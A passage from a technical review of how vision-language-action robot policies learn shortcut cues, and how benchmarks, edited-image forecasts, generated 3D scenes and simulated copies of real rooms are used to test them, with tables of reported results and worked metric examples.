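The margin runs from −1, where the model represents the situation exactly as it does the instructed task, to 1, where it represents it exactly as it does the task that goes with the cue. Calculating it takes only the first image of each training demonstration, paired with the other task's instruction. Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint difference, models with higher margins usually took more shortcuts (a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect agreement). But the margin does not measure whether the arm would complete the task, and calculating it requires knowing which cue to test.

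The researchers also blocked the flow of image or language information at individual network layers to see how the margin changed. In the early layers, image information generally pushed the planned action towards the cue. In SmolVLA, language information in later layers largely reversed this effect, but the correction was weak or absent in models prone to shortcuts.

The proposed remedy, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier during training that predicts the task from the image features alone. As the classifier improves, the visual part of the model is trained to make that prediction harder. The image features therefore keep changing, which makes the instruction a more stable source of information about the task. The table shows the change in the LIBERO viewpoint test.

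| Model | Success in crossed trials | Shortcut rate | Success in matched trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| SmolVLA with an older backbone | 4% → 64% | 45% → 0% | 37% → 66% |
| MiniVLA | 0% → 26% | 100% → 0% | 50% → 44% |
| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

The averages for π0.5 combine two training runs in which scrubbing worked and a third in which the shortcut rate stayed at about 90%.

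Scrubbing changed how much the cue influenced the action but didn't erase the cue. After training, a simple classifier could still identify the task from the image features. Scrubbing needs a label for each demonstration's task but not for the cue, so in principle a developer could use it without knowing what the cue is. In practice, the researchers still needed to know the cue, because they chose the strength of scrubbing for each model by checking its results in crossed trials and had no reliable way to choose it from matched trials alone. They tested only pairs of tasks, and scrubbing sometimes lowered success in matched trials.

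The final experiments used a real two-armed robot that had to place a cup on the left or the right. In one, the cup's colour indicated the correct side during training. In another, a blue towel in the background also did. Each result comes from one trained copy and 40 crossed trials.

| Cue and model | Success without scrubbing | Shortcut rate without scrubbing | Success with scrubbing | Shortcut rate with scrubbing |
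|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup colour, SmolVLA | 77.5% | 0% | 95% | 2.5% |
| Cup colour, older backbone | 57.5% | 17.5% | 87.5% | 0% |
| Colour and towel, SmolVLA | 47.5% | 27.5% | 92.5% | 0% |
| Colour and towel, older backbone | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

SmolVLA took no shortcuts in the LIBERO test or in another simulated test where the background colour was the cue. On the real robot, it took shortcuts in more than a quarter of trials once there were two cues. A model that takes no shortcuts with one cue may therefore still take them with a stronger one.

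The link between cue and task in the data makes a shortcut possible, but whether a model learns it also depends on the model's backbone, its earlier training and the training method. Of the remedies so far, a shared third task is easier to trust because it encourages the policy to use the instruction and needs no tuning. Scrubbing may be useful when collecting more data isn't possible. Nobody has yet compared the two on the same robot and tasks.

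Researchers also disagree about which part of the model matters. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) attributes differences in robustness to how signals from the vision-language model reach the part that controls movement, rather than to the vision-language model itself. However, it measured success under changed conditions, not shortcut rates, and the model it proposes succeeded in only 9.8% of trials when the camera moved.

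### Benchmarks that change one condition

Most robustness tests replace a condition with a new one rather than with the one from another task. Several use LIBERO, where many models succeed more than 90% of the time. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LIBERO-PRO* that those scores are not very informative, because the standard test repeats the training tasks with barely visible changes in where the objects start.

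Zhou and colleagues varied the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself and the surroundings. OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 all did badly when the objects' positions or the task changed, with success rates often falling from above 90% to near zero. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once an object was shifted by more than 0.2 simulator units, while π0.5 still had some success up to about 0.4 units.

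When the researchers replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a tin of soup, the robot arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed its gripper on air at the usual spot. It also carried out the usual task when the instruction was a string of random letters. These results are good evidence that the instruction had little influence, but weaker evidence that the policy had a wrong goal. A policy trained without demonstrations of stopping has not learned a correct response to a missing bottle or a nonsense instruction.

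*LIBERO-Plus* covers seven kinds of change in 10,030 test tasks. Under standard conditions, π0 succeeded in 94.2% of trials and OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA, in 97.6%. The last column shows results for OpenVLA-OFT after further training on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations generated by the same automatic pipeline as the test tasks.

| What changed | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT after varied training |
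|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 13.8% | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| Robot's starting pose | 6.0% | 21.7% | 30.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 58.8% | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Lighting | 85.0% | 92.7% | 94.9% |
| Background | 81.4% | 91.0% | 93.9% |
| Image noise | 79.0% | 78.6% | 89.3% |
| Object layout | 68.9% | 68.7% | 77.6% |

Varied training nearly solved the camera problem but not the starting-pose problem. The 92.8% figure applies to new camera positions from the same generator, and other camera changes could be harder.

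Separate tests of the layout changes showed that adding distracting objects made little difference to several models, but moving the target lowered their success sharply. These models apparently recognized the scene well enough to ignore clutter, but relied on the target being in its usual place. The models also seemed to cope well with reworded instructions, but for OpenVLA-OFT this was apparently because it made little use of them. With a blank instruction, it did about as well as before on the LIBERO tasks that differ in which object to pick up.

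Newer policies do much better overall. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus, including 96.2% with changed starting poses, but only 60.9% with moved cameras, where the best competing model reached about 76%. *ViewDreamer* (2026), which targets camera changes, raised success under them from 40.7% to 53.6%. Robustness to one change does not guarantee robustness to another. *X-World* (2026) beat an earlier model by about 41 points when the robot's starting pose changed but did 16 points worse with image noise.

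LIBERO-PRO scores have risen too. In *VISTA* (2026), an agent improved its harness, the software around its models, through exploration. Its success rate on the altered tasks rose from 19% to 98% in one group and from 7% to 89% in another. These scores aren't directly comparable with those of Zhou and colleagues, because an agent that improves through exploration has more information than a fixed policy attempting a changed task for the first time.

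*RoboSeed* (2026) reports success rates of about 61% with changed starting poses and 94% with changed backgrounds. These percentages do not show which cue matters most because, as the paper warns, the changes may not be equally difficult. For example, moving a camera to twice its distance is a bigger change than recolouring a wall.

A high score with new backgrounds also doesn't show that a policy ignores backgrounds, because a new background belongs to no task and so can't suggest the wrong one. In LIBERO-Plus, π0 succeeded in 81.4% of trials with new backgrounds. In the simulated background test in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, where each task had its own background in training, π0 took the shortcut in every crossed trial. These results don't conflict, because the training data were different, but they show why a robustness test can't replace a crossed test.

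Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* that a lower score on LIBERO-PRO or LIBERO-Plus doesn't prove that a model is too closely tuned to the original benchmark. Both tests go beyond the training conditions, so the model may only generalize poorly. In their own test, the researchers changed only things that already varied in training. They used CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot attempts chains of five tasks with blocks. The blocks start in varied positions during training but in fixed positions in the official test. When the researchers drew the test positions from the training range, one policy's average fell from 4.17 completed tasks to 3.14.

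They also built a small policy that receives a number for each task instead of a written instruction. It has about 90 million parameters, while many VLAs have billions. It still came within one percentage point of the best published result on three of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. This shows that a model can score highly on LIBERO without understanding language. It doesn't prove that other models ignore instructions, because the number still identified the task. The same design scored only 18.8% on RoboCasa, a benchmark with much more varied kitchens, where the best published result was 79.2%.

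A cleaner way to test language is to change only the instruction. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) does this with four recent policies, starting the objects and the robot in the same state each time. It compares each policy's behaviour under the original instruction, one that names a different object, and a random sentence. Any systematic difference in behaviour must then come from the words.

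### Forecasting failures from edited pictures

Setting up every changed condition with a real robot takes a lot of time. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, tried to forecast the effects from edited photographs instead. Their method, RoboART, works as follows:

1. It takes camera images from the start of ordinary trials, and an image generator edits them according to a written request, such as adding a person close to the table.
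2. The generator makes four versions of each edit. A vision-language model picks the best one, or rejects all four.
3. The robot's policy processes the edited image, and the program measures how far the resulting internal representation lies from those of ordinary images.
4. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the image counts as unusual. The predicted success rate is the share of edited images that do not count as unusual.

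Both policies in the study succeeded in about 65% of ordinary trials, so the researchers set the threshold to mark about 35% of ordinary images as unusual.

RoboART checked its forecasts with more than 500 real grasping trials, covering two policies and twelve changes to the lighting, the table and the surroundings. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to 10%, while a person standing nearby made almost no difference. These effects were hard to guess, but RoboART correctly predicted that the table height would matter much more than the person.

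Across all twelve changes, the rank correlation between predicted and actual success was 0.8 for one policy and 0.7 for the other. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for the first policy and 19 for the second. With about 20 real trials per change, chance alone would cause an average error of up to about 9 points even if the forecasts were perfect. The first policy's forecasts were therefore about as accurate as the trials could show, but the second's were clearly less accurate.

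The forecasts also helped the researchers choose what to train on. They collected about 100 new demonstrations for each of the three changes with the worst predicted results, and success under those changes rose two- to sevenfold. Success also improved under other changes to the lighting and the table's colour.

RoboART detects unfamiliar images, so it would probably miss many shortcuts. In a crossed test, the camera viewpoint is familiar, and a policy that ignores the instruction will represent the scene much as it did in training. RoboART would then predict success when the robot was about to do the wrong task. The action margin compares the scene with each task separately, so it can use the same similarity to training as a warning sign.

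### What a 3D world adds

An edited image has no underlying 3D model. Majumdar and colleagues edited the images from the overhead and wrist cameras separately, so an added bin could differ in shape or position between them. Their lighting edits changed the colours but not the shadows. In a 3D world, the renderer draws every camera's view from the same objects and lights, so moving the bin once moves it correctly in every view.

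An edited picture also shows only the first moment of a task. RoboART can predict that a robot will fail, but not what it will do instead. In a simulated kitchen, the robot's movements determine the next image, so the tester can see whether the robot brings the glass, brings the mug late or knocks both over. A program can count successes and shortcuts by reading the objects' coordinates. The tester can also change properties that a camera can't see, such as the mug's weight.

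Edited photographs start from the real robot's cameras, so most of each image is real, and the edits need only a written description. Majumdar and colleagues point out that building an accurate simulator for a camera-guided robot in a new place can take months. Testers could sensibly use edited photographs to screen many visible changes with little effort, and build 3D scenes for the changes that look dangerous and for all crossed tests.

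All these methods require somebody to suspect a cue before testing it. Majumdar and colleagues chose their twelve changes by hand, and Xing and colleagues knew about the viewpoint cue because they had planted it. Automatic search for scenes where the agent fails can ease this problem, but only for factors the search can vary.

Testing each suspected cue on its own isn't enough. Suppose a robot has learned to place a cup on the left when a blue towel is behind it, and the left-hand cups in training were also purple. If a tester changes only the cup's colour, the towel still indicates the correct side and the robot passes. To catch the robot's reliance on the towel, the tester has to swap the towel alone or both cues together. With 20 suspected cues, there are 190 possible pairs.

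Some cues are also hard to think of. In a simulated task where a robot stacks one block on another, Jiang and colleagues rested the target block on a third block instead of the table, an arrangement about as common in training as the official one. Policies that had scored highly and had coped when the instruction reversed the two blocks did much worse. The researchers suggest that the single fixed camera made height hard to judge, so the policies may have acted as if every block sat on the table. Changing the colours, background or lighting would not have revealed this failure.

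## Measured variety of generated scenes and the search for rare ones

Generated scenes can reveal that an agent relies on a cue nobody thought to test, but only if following that cue is a mistake in some of them. Developers rarely measure directly whether a generator produces such scenes. They mostly report whether each scene works in a simulator and, less often, how much the scenes differ from one another.

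### Checking that a scene works

A program can check most of a scene's validity from its stored objects. It counts objects that overlap or stick out of the room, simulates gravity to find objects that fall or slide, and tests whether an agent can reach what it needs. Ye and colleagues warn that the results depend on the simulator. An object that is stable in one physics engine may behave incorrectly in another, yet most studies use only one. Most checks examine scenes at rest, so they miss faults that appear only when objects collide, slide or bend.

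Some studies also assess whether objects are arranged sensibly. In *SceneMosaic*, Ran, Mo and colleagues (2026) tested several generators on the same 100 room descriptions, or on pictures made from them. The language model GPT-5.5 judged whether the objects were in reasonable positions. The comparison included Holodeck, an earlier system that designs rooms with a language model.

| Generator | Position score (out of 100) | Collision rate | Navigability |
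|---|---|---|---|
| Holodeck | 49.8 | 12.1% | 99.5% |
| SAGE | 59.8 | 1.8% | 90.1% |
| SceneSmith | 83.5 | 0.7% | 96.9% |
| Ran and colleagues' generator | 84.3 | 0.0% | 99.2% |

Holodeck's rooms were the easiest to move around in, but objects in them often overlapped. A single validity score would hide this difference. A generator could also score well in all three columns by producing nearly the same room every time.

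Wang and colleagues report three validity figures for EmbodiedGen V2, the generator used in the tabletop training study. Each comes from a different test:

- People accepted 96.5% of 200 generated objects. They judged whether each object matched the request, had a believable shape and seemed usable in a simulator. Without the automatic quality checks, they accepted 91.0%.
- "Collision success" was 98.6%. Despite the name, this is not the share of objects without overlaps. A simulated arm tried to grasp each object from above and lift it, four times from different angles, and succeeded in 98.6% of attempts.
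- People judged 83.3% of 150 complete worlds, or 125, usable without repair. They checked that the world suited the task, that the objects had sensible sizes and positions and stayed put, and that the robot could carry out the task.

The sample had only 150 worlds, so the true share of usable ones could be from about 77% to 88%. At the reported rate, about 17% of worlds need repair. That may be tolerable in training, but a tester who skipped the inspection could blame the robot for a fault in the world.

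The 150 worlds contain 778 objects from 128 categories, so the objects are varied. But each world came from a different task description, so these figures don't measure how much two worlds made for the same task would differ.

### Measuring how much scenes differ

Measures of variety are less standardized. None of the 22 measures in Ye and colleagues' summary covers the variety of layouts. Studies of layout generators have used several:

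- *M3DLayout* (2025) reports category entropy, which is highest when every kind of object is equally common. It also measures the spacing between objects of the same kind and how much the scenes' written descriptions differ in meaning.
- *VoxScene* (2026) measures how many of the available object models a generator actually uses. It reports that earlier generators often kept returning to a narrow selection.
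- *OptiScene* (2025) uses the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) as a joint measure of realism and diversity. FID compares the average and the spread of image features in generated pictures with those in reference pictures.
- *EnvDreamer* generates 16 homes from each description and compares their numbers of rooms and objects and how the rooms connect. For a two-bedroom student flat, it reports an average of 29 objects with a standard deviation of 8.

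A generator could score well on all of these measures and still put every mug by a sink, even if it used thousands of different mugs and sinks in kitchens of many shapes and styles. FID might even favour this placement, because if the reference kitchens all have mugs by the sink, moving the mugs elsewhere makes the generated kitchens less like the reference ones.

Object co-occurrence comes closer to what matters. *EnvDreamer* calculates the pointwise mutual information of pairs of object categories, which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

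$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)=\log_2\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Averaging this over all combinations of values gives the mutual information that Xing and colleagues use. In the generated homes, beds, wardrobes and night stands are strongly associated with one another, as are fridges, stoves, sinks and counters. These patterns are realistic, but they only describe which objects share a room. A kitchen with a mug and a sink counts the same whether the mug is by the sink or on the windowsill.

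A developer who suspects that the robot relies on the sink to find the mug could measure the risk by counting the kitchens where the mug is more than half a metre from the sink and another object the robot could carry is next to the sink. This is easy if the generator stores coordinates. The proportion of such kitchens estimates $\alpha$, the share of distinguishing scenes, which the theorems depend on.

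### Whether language models repeat conventional layouts

Few studies seem to have directly counted how often language-model generators put objects in their usual places. The closest measurement comes from a study of rearranging furniture. In *SceneDesigner3D*, Yeshwanth and Dai (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 a furnished room, a written request and a list of design principles. They ran the model three times on each room and compared the results.

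Their measure compares two layouts by the relations in each, such as two objects being less than 0.6 metres apart, one object being on top of another, or an object being close to a wall. A relation that appears in both layouts scores 1 if it is in the same place in both, and otherwise $1-m/d$, where $m$ is the distance between the two places and $d$ is the length of the floor's diagonal, or 0 if that is negative. The similarity of the two layouts is the sum of these scores divided by the number of distinct relations that appear in either layout.

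The diversity score is 1 minus the average similarity of the three pairs of layouts. It is 0 if all the layouts are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

The three runs scored 0.18 to 0.28, depending on the collection of rooms. Yeshwanth and Dai's method scored 0.74 to 0.80 with the same model. It starts from eight design ideas, has the model repeatedly revise the programs that place the furniture, and keeps an archive of good layouts in which the largest objects stand in different places.

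Every run started from the same furniture arrangement and tended to stay close to it, and the request also fixed part of the result, so the low scores don't prove that the model prefers conventional rooms. The model could produce more variety when the procedure called for it, scoring 0.61 in a test on 15 rooms where it generated several designs without the repeated revision. Running a generator 10,000 times may therefore give much less variety than asking it for layouts that differ from one another.

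A high diversity score would not guarantee useful exceptions either. Suppose a kitchen has 60 relations, two of which involve the mug, and moving only the mug replaces those two with two others. The similarity between the two layouts is then 58/62, so the diversity score is only 0.06, even though the move may turn the kitchen into a distinguishing scene. Rearranging all the furniture while keeping the mug by the sink would score far higher. The archive has the same limitation because it sorts layouts only by the positions of the largest objects.

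Ran and colleagues create variety by splitting a room into local units, such as a desk and the things on it, making several versions of each unit, and combining them. Five units with four versions each give $4^5 = 1{,}024$ candidate rooms, from which the system picks a few that differ strongly. In the full set of combinations, one unit's arrangement can't be predicted from another's, which removes one source of spurious cues. But each object stays in its own unit, so a mug on the counter would presumably be there in every version.

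Language models can also be expected to reproduce common associations between objects. *ESC* (2023), an early method for finding objects in homes, used a language model to estimate how likely the target was to be near each object the agent had seen. Such estimates help an agent search, but if a similar model also places the objects in generated homes, they will be right more often there than in homes where people leave things lying around. An agent that relies on them could therefore do better in generated homes than in real ones.

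### How plausibility checks remove exceptions

A generator designed to produce plausible rooms can leave out distinguishing scenes even when no single room contains a mistake. For example, a mug by the sink is plausible in any one home, but a set of 10,000 homes in which every mug is by the sink is implausible. A judge who sees one room at a time can't notice this.

Automatic checks can make rare scenes even rarer. A vision-language model that looks for misplaced items may reject a mug on a bathroom shelf or on the floor beside a sofa, although people leave mugs there. A reachability check may reject a home where the mug is at the back of a high cupboard.

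Suppose the mug is away from the sink in 2% of a generator's homes, and all of these homes are distinguishing scenes. If a plausibility check accepts 71% of the other homes but only 20% of these, it accepts about 70% overall, which looks unremarkable. But the share of distinguishing scenes falls from 2% to about 0.6%, so a tester drawing accepted homes at random would need about 520, instead of about 150, for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

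Developers have good reasons to filter strictly. *EnvDreamer* tests its homes for consistent physics, reachable places and tasks that can be completed, and accepts about 70% at its normal setting. A stricter setting that accepted about half raised agents' success at finding objects by 2 to 4 percentage points. With the number of homes held at 10,000, filtering raised success on one benchmark from 40.5% to 47.2%. Using 20,000 unchecked homes gave slightly better results than 10,000 checked ones on all four benchmarks, although the paper concludes that the checked homes are at least as good. These scores could reveal that the filter had removed distinguishing scenes only if the benchmarks contained such scenes.

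Scenes that fail physics checks need different treatment from scenes that fail plausibility checks. A home where the mug has sunk into the counter is useless, and developers can discard it. They could keep a home with a mug in an odd place and label it, so that they can control how often such homes appear. Developers can also request unusual scenes. With Wang and colleagues' system, they could ask for a mug on the windowsill and a glass by the sink, but they would first have to suspect that a glass by the sink might cause the agent problems.

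### Searching for scenes that suit one agent

An agent's behaviour can guide what a generator makes next, which avoids waiting for a useful scene to turn up. Yeo, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026) built a small version of such a system in *Towards Adaptive Environment Generation for Training Embodied Agents*. A trained agent searches for an object, such as a fridge, in a generated house. A language model then examines a top-down picture of the agent's path and records whether the agent succeeded, what it did badly (such as passing too close to furniture) and what kind of change would challenge it.

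The language model then picks one object and how far to move or turn it. A program moves the object in small steps and stops before the object hits anything. The model is given the updated floor plan and makes the next change. Because language models often misjudge distances, Yeo and colleagues also tried asking the model whether each change had the intended effect.

In the researchers' example, the loop created narrower passages. The study is only a proof of concept, because they did not systematically compare these changes with random ones or retrain the agent in the new houses.

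Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Failures to Learnable Worlds*, did both with a more developed system called WEDGE. It also works on finding objects in homes, and goes through these steps:

1. The agent attempts a set of searches, and a program records measurements of each one, such as the size of the house, the length of the route and how visible the target was.
2. A language model sees 15 successes and 15 failures. It proposes features that might explain the difference, each written as a short program.
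3. The system tests each feature on all the searches. It keeps a feature only if, among other conditions, success rates differ by at least 10 points between the third of searches with the lowest values and the third with the highest.
4. It picks the feature with the largest gap and creates searches with values for which the agent does badly. To do this, it moves the target, changes the starting point or generates a new house.
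5. The agent attempts each new search five times. The system keeps those in which it succeeds two or three times.
6. The agent learns from the selected searches, and the process can start again.

The researchers tried this with three agents. DD-PPO is a policy trained by reinforcement learning in ProcTHOR houses. Uni-NaVid is a vision-language navigation model trained in scans of real buildings. Gemini 3.8 Flash is a general-purpose model, which they used without fine-tuning but gave a written example of one of its own successful searches. DD-PPO mostly failed when the target was visible from few places in its room. The other two mostly failed when they had to cover much of the route before the target came into view.

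The comparison agents trained on the same number of searches, trajectories or written examples. One group received random ones, and the other received those based on searches that the agent often failed, whatever the reason. The table gives success rates in ProcTHOR houses and in HM3D, a collection of scanned real buildings.

| Agent and test | Before | Random searches | Hard searches | WEDGE, one round | WEDGE, two rounds |
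|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD-PPO, ProcTHOR | 82.1% | 82.3% | 82.4% | 85.4% | 85.6% |
| Uni-NaVid, ProcTHOR | 51.6% | 46.6% | 53.1% | 54.5% | 55.7% |
| Uni-NaVid, HM3D | 69.2% | 67.1% | 69.0% | 71.4% | 73.4% |
| Gemini, ProcTHOR | 41.0% | 40.7% | 41.8% | 43.7% | 44.3% |
| Gemini, HM3D | 57.9% | 58.0% | 60.9% | 63.5% | 64.2% |

After one round, DD-PPO scored 3 points higher when trained with WEDGE than when trained on hard searches, a gap that chance would not easily produce in 1,550 test searches. The other leads, of 1.4 to 2.6 points, could be due to chance, especially for Gemini, which had only 300 searches in each test. But WEDGE led in all five comparisons, and its two gains in real buildings came without any training there.

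DD-PPO also did slightly better after training in the 668 environments selected in step 5 (85.4%) than in all 4,215 that matched its weakness (84.4%). Targeting a known weakness cut the trial runs needed to find the same number of hard object placements from 42,000 to about 21,000.

### Weak skills and wrong goals

Both systems search for difficulty, meaning scenes where the agent fails, but a failure may come from a weak skill or a wrong goal. Searching for divergence instead means looking for scenes where pursuing the proxy and pursuing the intended goal lead to different results.

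In the notation of the theorems, a simple divergence score is the proxy return minus the intended return:

$$D(\pi;\theta)=V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)-V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

The table applies it to a robot that usually fetches whatever is by the sink.

| Kitchen | What the robot does | Intended return | Proxy return | Divergence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug by the sink | Brings the mug | 1 | 1 | 0 |
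| Mug by the sink, lights off | Gets lost | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mug on the windowsill, glass by the sink | Brings the glass | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A search for difficult scenes doesn't distinguish the second kitchen from the third. That may be enough for training, since practice in the third kitchen can correct the robot's reliance on the proxy even if no one has identified it. But a tester who wants to know why a robot fails needs to tell the two kitchens apart, because a robot that fails in the second needs practice in the dark, while one that fails in the third needs practice with mugs in more places.

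WEDGE's selection would also discard most scenes that expose a firmly learned proxy. If the agent has a chance $p$ of succeeding in each run, independently of the others, the chance of two or three successes in five runs is

$$10p^2(1-p)^3+10p^3(1-p)^2=10p^2(1-p)^2$$

This is 62.5% when $p$ is 0.5, but only about 2% when $p$ is 0.05. A robot that brings the glass 95 times out of 100 would therefore rarely practise in the kitchen that could correct it, and one that always brings the glass would never practise there. Zhang and colleagues have a practical reason for this rule, because two of their three agents learn only from their own successes.

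A planner that knows where everything is could help determine whether a task is possible in a given scene. If the planner can fetch the mug but the robot fails in all five attempts, the task is possible and the robot has something to learn. The robot would then need a demonstration from the planner, because it has no successful attempt of its own to copy.

WEDGE already records measurements that could help reveal a wrong goal, including the number of "decoy" rooms, where the target would plausibly be but isn't, and how often the agent enters a wrong room. An agent that fails mainly in homes with decoy rooms may be relying too much on room type. However, the weaknesses WEDGE reported concerned visibility, the number of rooms on the route and how remote the target's room was.

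Neither Yeo and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues searched for divergence. In the crossed tests with robot arms, researchers set an instruction against a cue in simulated 3D scenes, but they chose the cue and built each conflict by hand. Abdel Sadek and colleagues combined an automatic search with a separate score for the proxy, but only in 2D mazes.

The same components could work in a 3D home. A language model could suggest proxies that fit the training homes, such as "bring whatever is nearest the sink" or "bring the smallest thing on the counter", and write a short program to score each one. The generator would then search for valid homes where an agent pursuing the proxy would bring something other than the mug. After several runs in each home, the tester would compare the robot's proxy return with its true return. This would let the tester try hundreds of suspected proxies without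 building each home by hand, but it would not reveal a proxy that neither the tester nor the language model had thought of.

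## Simulated and real trials compared in captured scenes

If a robot pursues a wrong goal in a generated kitchen, this matters only if it would do the same in a real one. To test how well simulated results carry over, researchers build a simulated copy of a real place, run the same policies in both, and compare the outcomes. These paired trials often predict well which of several policies will do best, but they are much less useful for explaining why a policy fails.

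### Two measures of agreement

Let $R_i$ be the success rate of policy $i$ in the real place and $S_i$ its success rate in the copy. The Pearson correlation coefficient measures how close these pairs of numbers come to a straight line:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)(S_i-\bar S)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2}}$$

The bars mark averages over the policies. The coefficient is 1 when all the points lie on one rising line, and near 0 when the simulated rates have no linear relation to the real ones.

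Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, added the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each policy, it looks for other policies that the simulation puts on the wrong side of it and takes the largest real difference in success among them. It then averages these differences over all $N$ policies:

$$\mathrm{MMRV}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\,|R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[(S_i<S_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\big]$$

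The bracket is 1 if the two orders disagree and 0 otherwise, so a perfect ranking scores 0. The table applies both measures to four invented policies and two copies of the same kitchen.

| Policy | Real kitchen | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| B | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| C | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| D | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Pearson correlation | | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| MMRV | | 0.05 | 0.20 |

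The real rates differ from their average by 30, 10, 0 and −40 points, and the first copy's simulated rates differ from theirs by 20, 0, 10 and −30. The products of these differences add up to 1,800, and the squares add up to 2,600 for the real rates and 1,400 for the simulated ones, so $r = 1800/\sqrt{2600\times1400} = 0.94$. Only B and C are in the wrong order, and their real rates differ by 10 points, so the MMRV is $(0+0.1+0.1+0)/4 = 0.05$. In the second copy, A, B and C are all in the wrong order, and the MMRV is $(0.3+0.2+0.3+0)/4 = 0.20$. A developer who relied on the second copy would choose C, which is 30 points worse than A in the real kitchen.

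A high correlation can also depend on one very weak policy. Without policy D, the correlation for the first copy falls from 0.94 to 0.65. Li and colleagues warn that the correlation is sensitive to the range of policies tested. Neither measure requires simulated and real success rates to match. In the first copy, success rates are on average 20 points lower than in the real trials.

### Turning a video into a scene a robot can act in

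A scan that looks right still lacks most of what a simulated robot needs. Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolaRiS*, describe a fairly quick way to supply it:

1. A person films the room for two to five minutes, with a printed calibration board in view that fixes the scale and the vertical direction.
2. Software works out where the camera was in each frame, fits Gaussian splats to the pictures and derives a mesh from them for collisions.
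3. The person films the robot separately. The software attaches each group of its splats to a part of the arm, so that they move with the joints. The same robot model then works in every scene.
4. A generative model turns photographs of the movable objects into separate textured meshes.
5. The user puts the room, robot and objects together and writes a success check. The system estimates each object's mass from a default density, unless the user enters a value.

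This takes less than 20 minutes of a person's time, and usually less than an hour in all.

*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a single video with the objects in place. It cuts one object out of the picture, fills in the background behind it, and repeats this until no movable objects remain. It then builds a mesh and a simplified collision shape for each object, and a vision-language model estimates the object's mass and friction. The whole process takes about five minutes per object.

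The simulated cameras have to match the real ones as well. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (Nishizawa, Ohkawa and colleagues, 2026) uses robots whose only cameras are wide-angle ones, one on each wrist. Its program renders the splat background and the object meshes separately, keeps whichever is nearer at each pixel, and distorts the result as the real lens would.

Finally, the same command has to move the simulated and real arms in the same way. Li and colleagues took commands recorded during real demonstrations, replayed them in simulation and measured how far the simulated hand strayed from the real hand's path. They then adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints to reduce the difference.

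### How well copies rank policies

In 2024, Li and colleagues built an early set of test scenes, called SIMPLER, by placing simulated objects in front of photographs of the real background. Across about 1,500 paired episodes with the robot policies of the time, the simulated and real results correlated strongly. However, most current policies use a camera on the robot's moving wrist, and a flat photograph can't supply its changing view.

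Captured 3D scenes solve that problem. The three evaluations below differ in what they compared.

| Evaluation | Policies | Places and tasks | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 5 VLAs | 6 scenes | Average correlation 0.83 |
| Ranawaka and colleagues | 5 policies on four tasks, 3 on three harder tasks | 7 tasks | Average correlation 0.91, MMRV 0.018 |
| Nishizawa and colleagues | 2 policies for each of three tasks | 3 scenes | Same policy ahead in 8 of 9 comparisons |

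The average correlation was 0.9 in the first version of the PolaRiS study and 0.83 in the final version, which has 600 real trials. Jain and colleagues scored partial progress, such as reaching and lifting the object, as well as complete success. The lowest correlation in any of their six scenes was 0.81. By contrast, nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95% on the LIBERO benchmark, although their real performance ranged from poor to good.

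The agreement depended on a step called co-training. Before the simulated trials, the researchers briefly trained each policy further on its original data mixed with about 350 simulated demonstrations from 15 other scenes. Without this step, the correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately. Experiments that separated visual errors from movement errors suggested that small visual differences, such as missing shadows, were the main cause. Errors in the physical settings mattered less. When the researchers randomly changed mass and friction by up to 20% and the controller settings by up to 10%, the correlation remained at least 0.76.

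Co-training makes the policy tested in the simulated copy slightly different from the one on the real robot. This may not matter for ranking policies, but it could matter for finding a wrong goal, because the extra training may weaken the policy's reliance on a spurious cue that the original still follows, or make it rely on a new one.

Ranawaka and colleagues avoided the problem by testing policies without adapting them to the simulator. The correlation was more than 0.59 higher in their scenes than in PolaRiS scenes. Jain and colleagues also found that PolaRiS works poorly without co-training. The average of 0.91 warrants some caution, though, because three of the seven tasks had only three policies each. With three policies, unrelated scores would give a correlation above 0.9 about one time in seven.

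Simulated success rates can be far from real ones even when the simulation ranks policies correctly. On the project page for NVIDIA's *SimFoundry*, one policy succeeds in 16% of real trials and 28% of simulated ones. In Nishizawa and colleagues' scenes, the average error was 31 percentage points.

The nine comparisons between policies rest on 20 real and 80 simulated trials for each policy in each scene. Simulated and real trials agreed on the better policy in eight of the nine. Guessing would do at least that well only about 2% of the time if the comparisons were independent, but they are not fully independent because the same three pairs of policies appear in all three scenes. In the one disagreement, the policies succeeded in 8 and 7 of 20 real trials, so their real order could easily be due to chance. Still, the second policy succeeded in 74% of simulated trials, far above its 35% in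 real ones.

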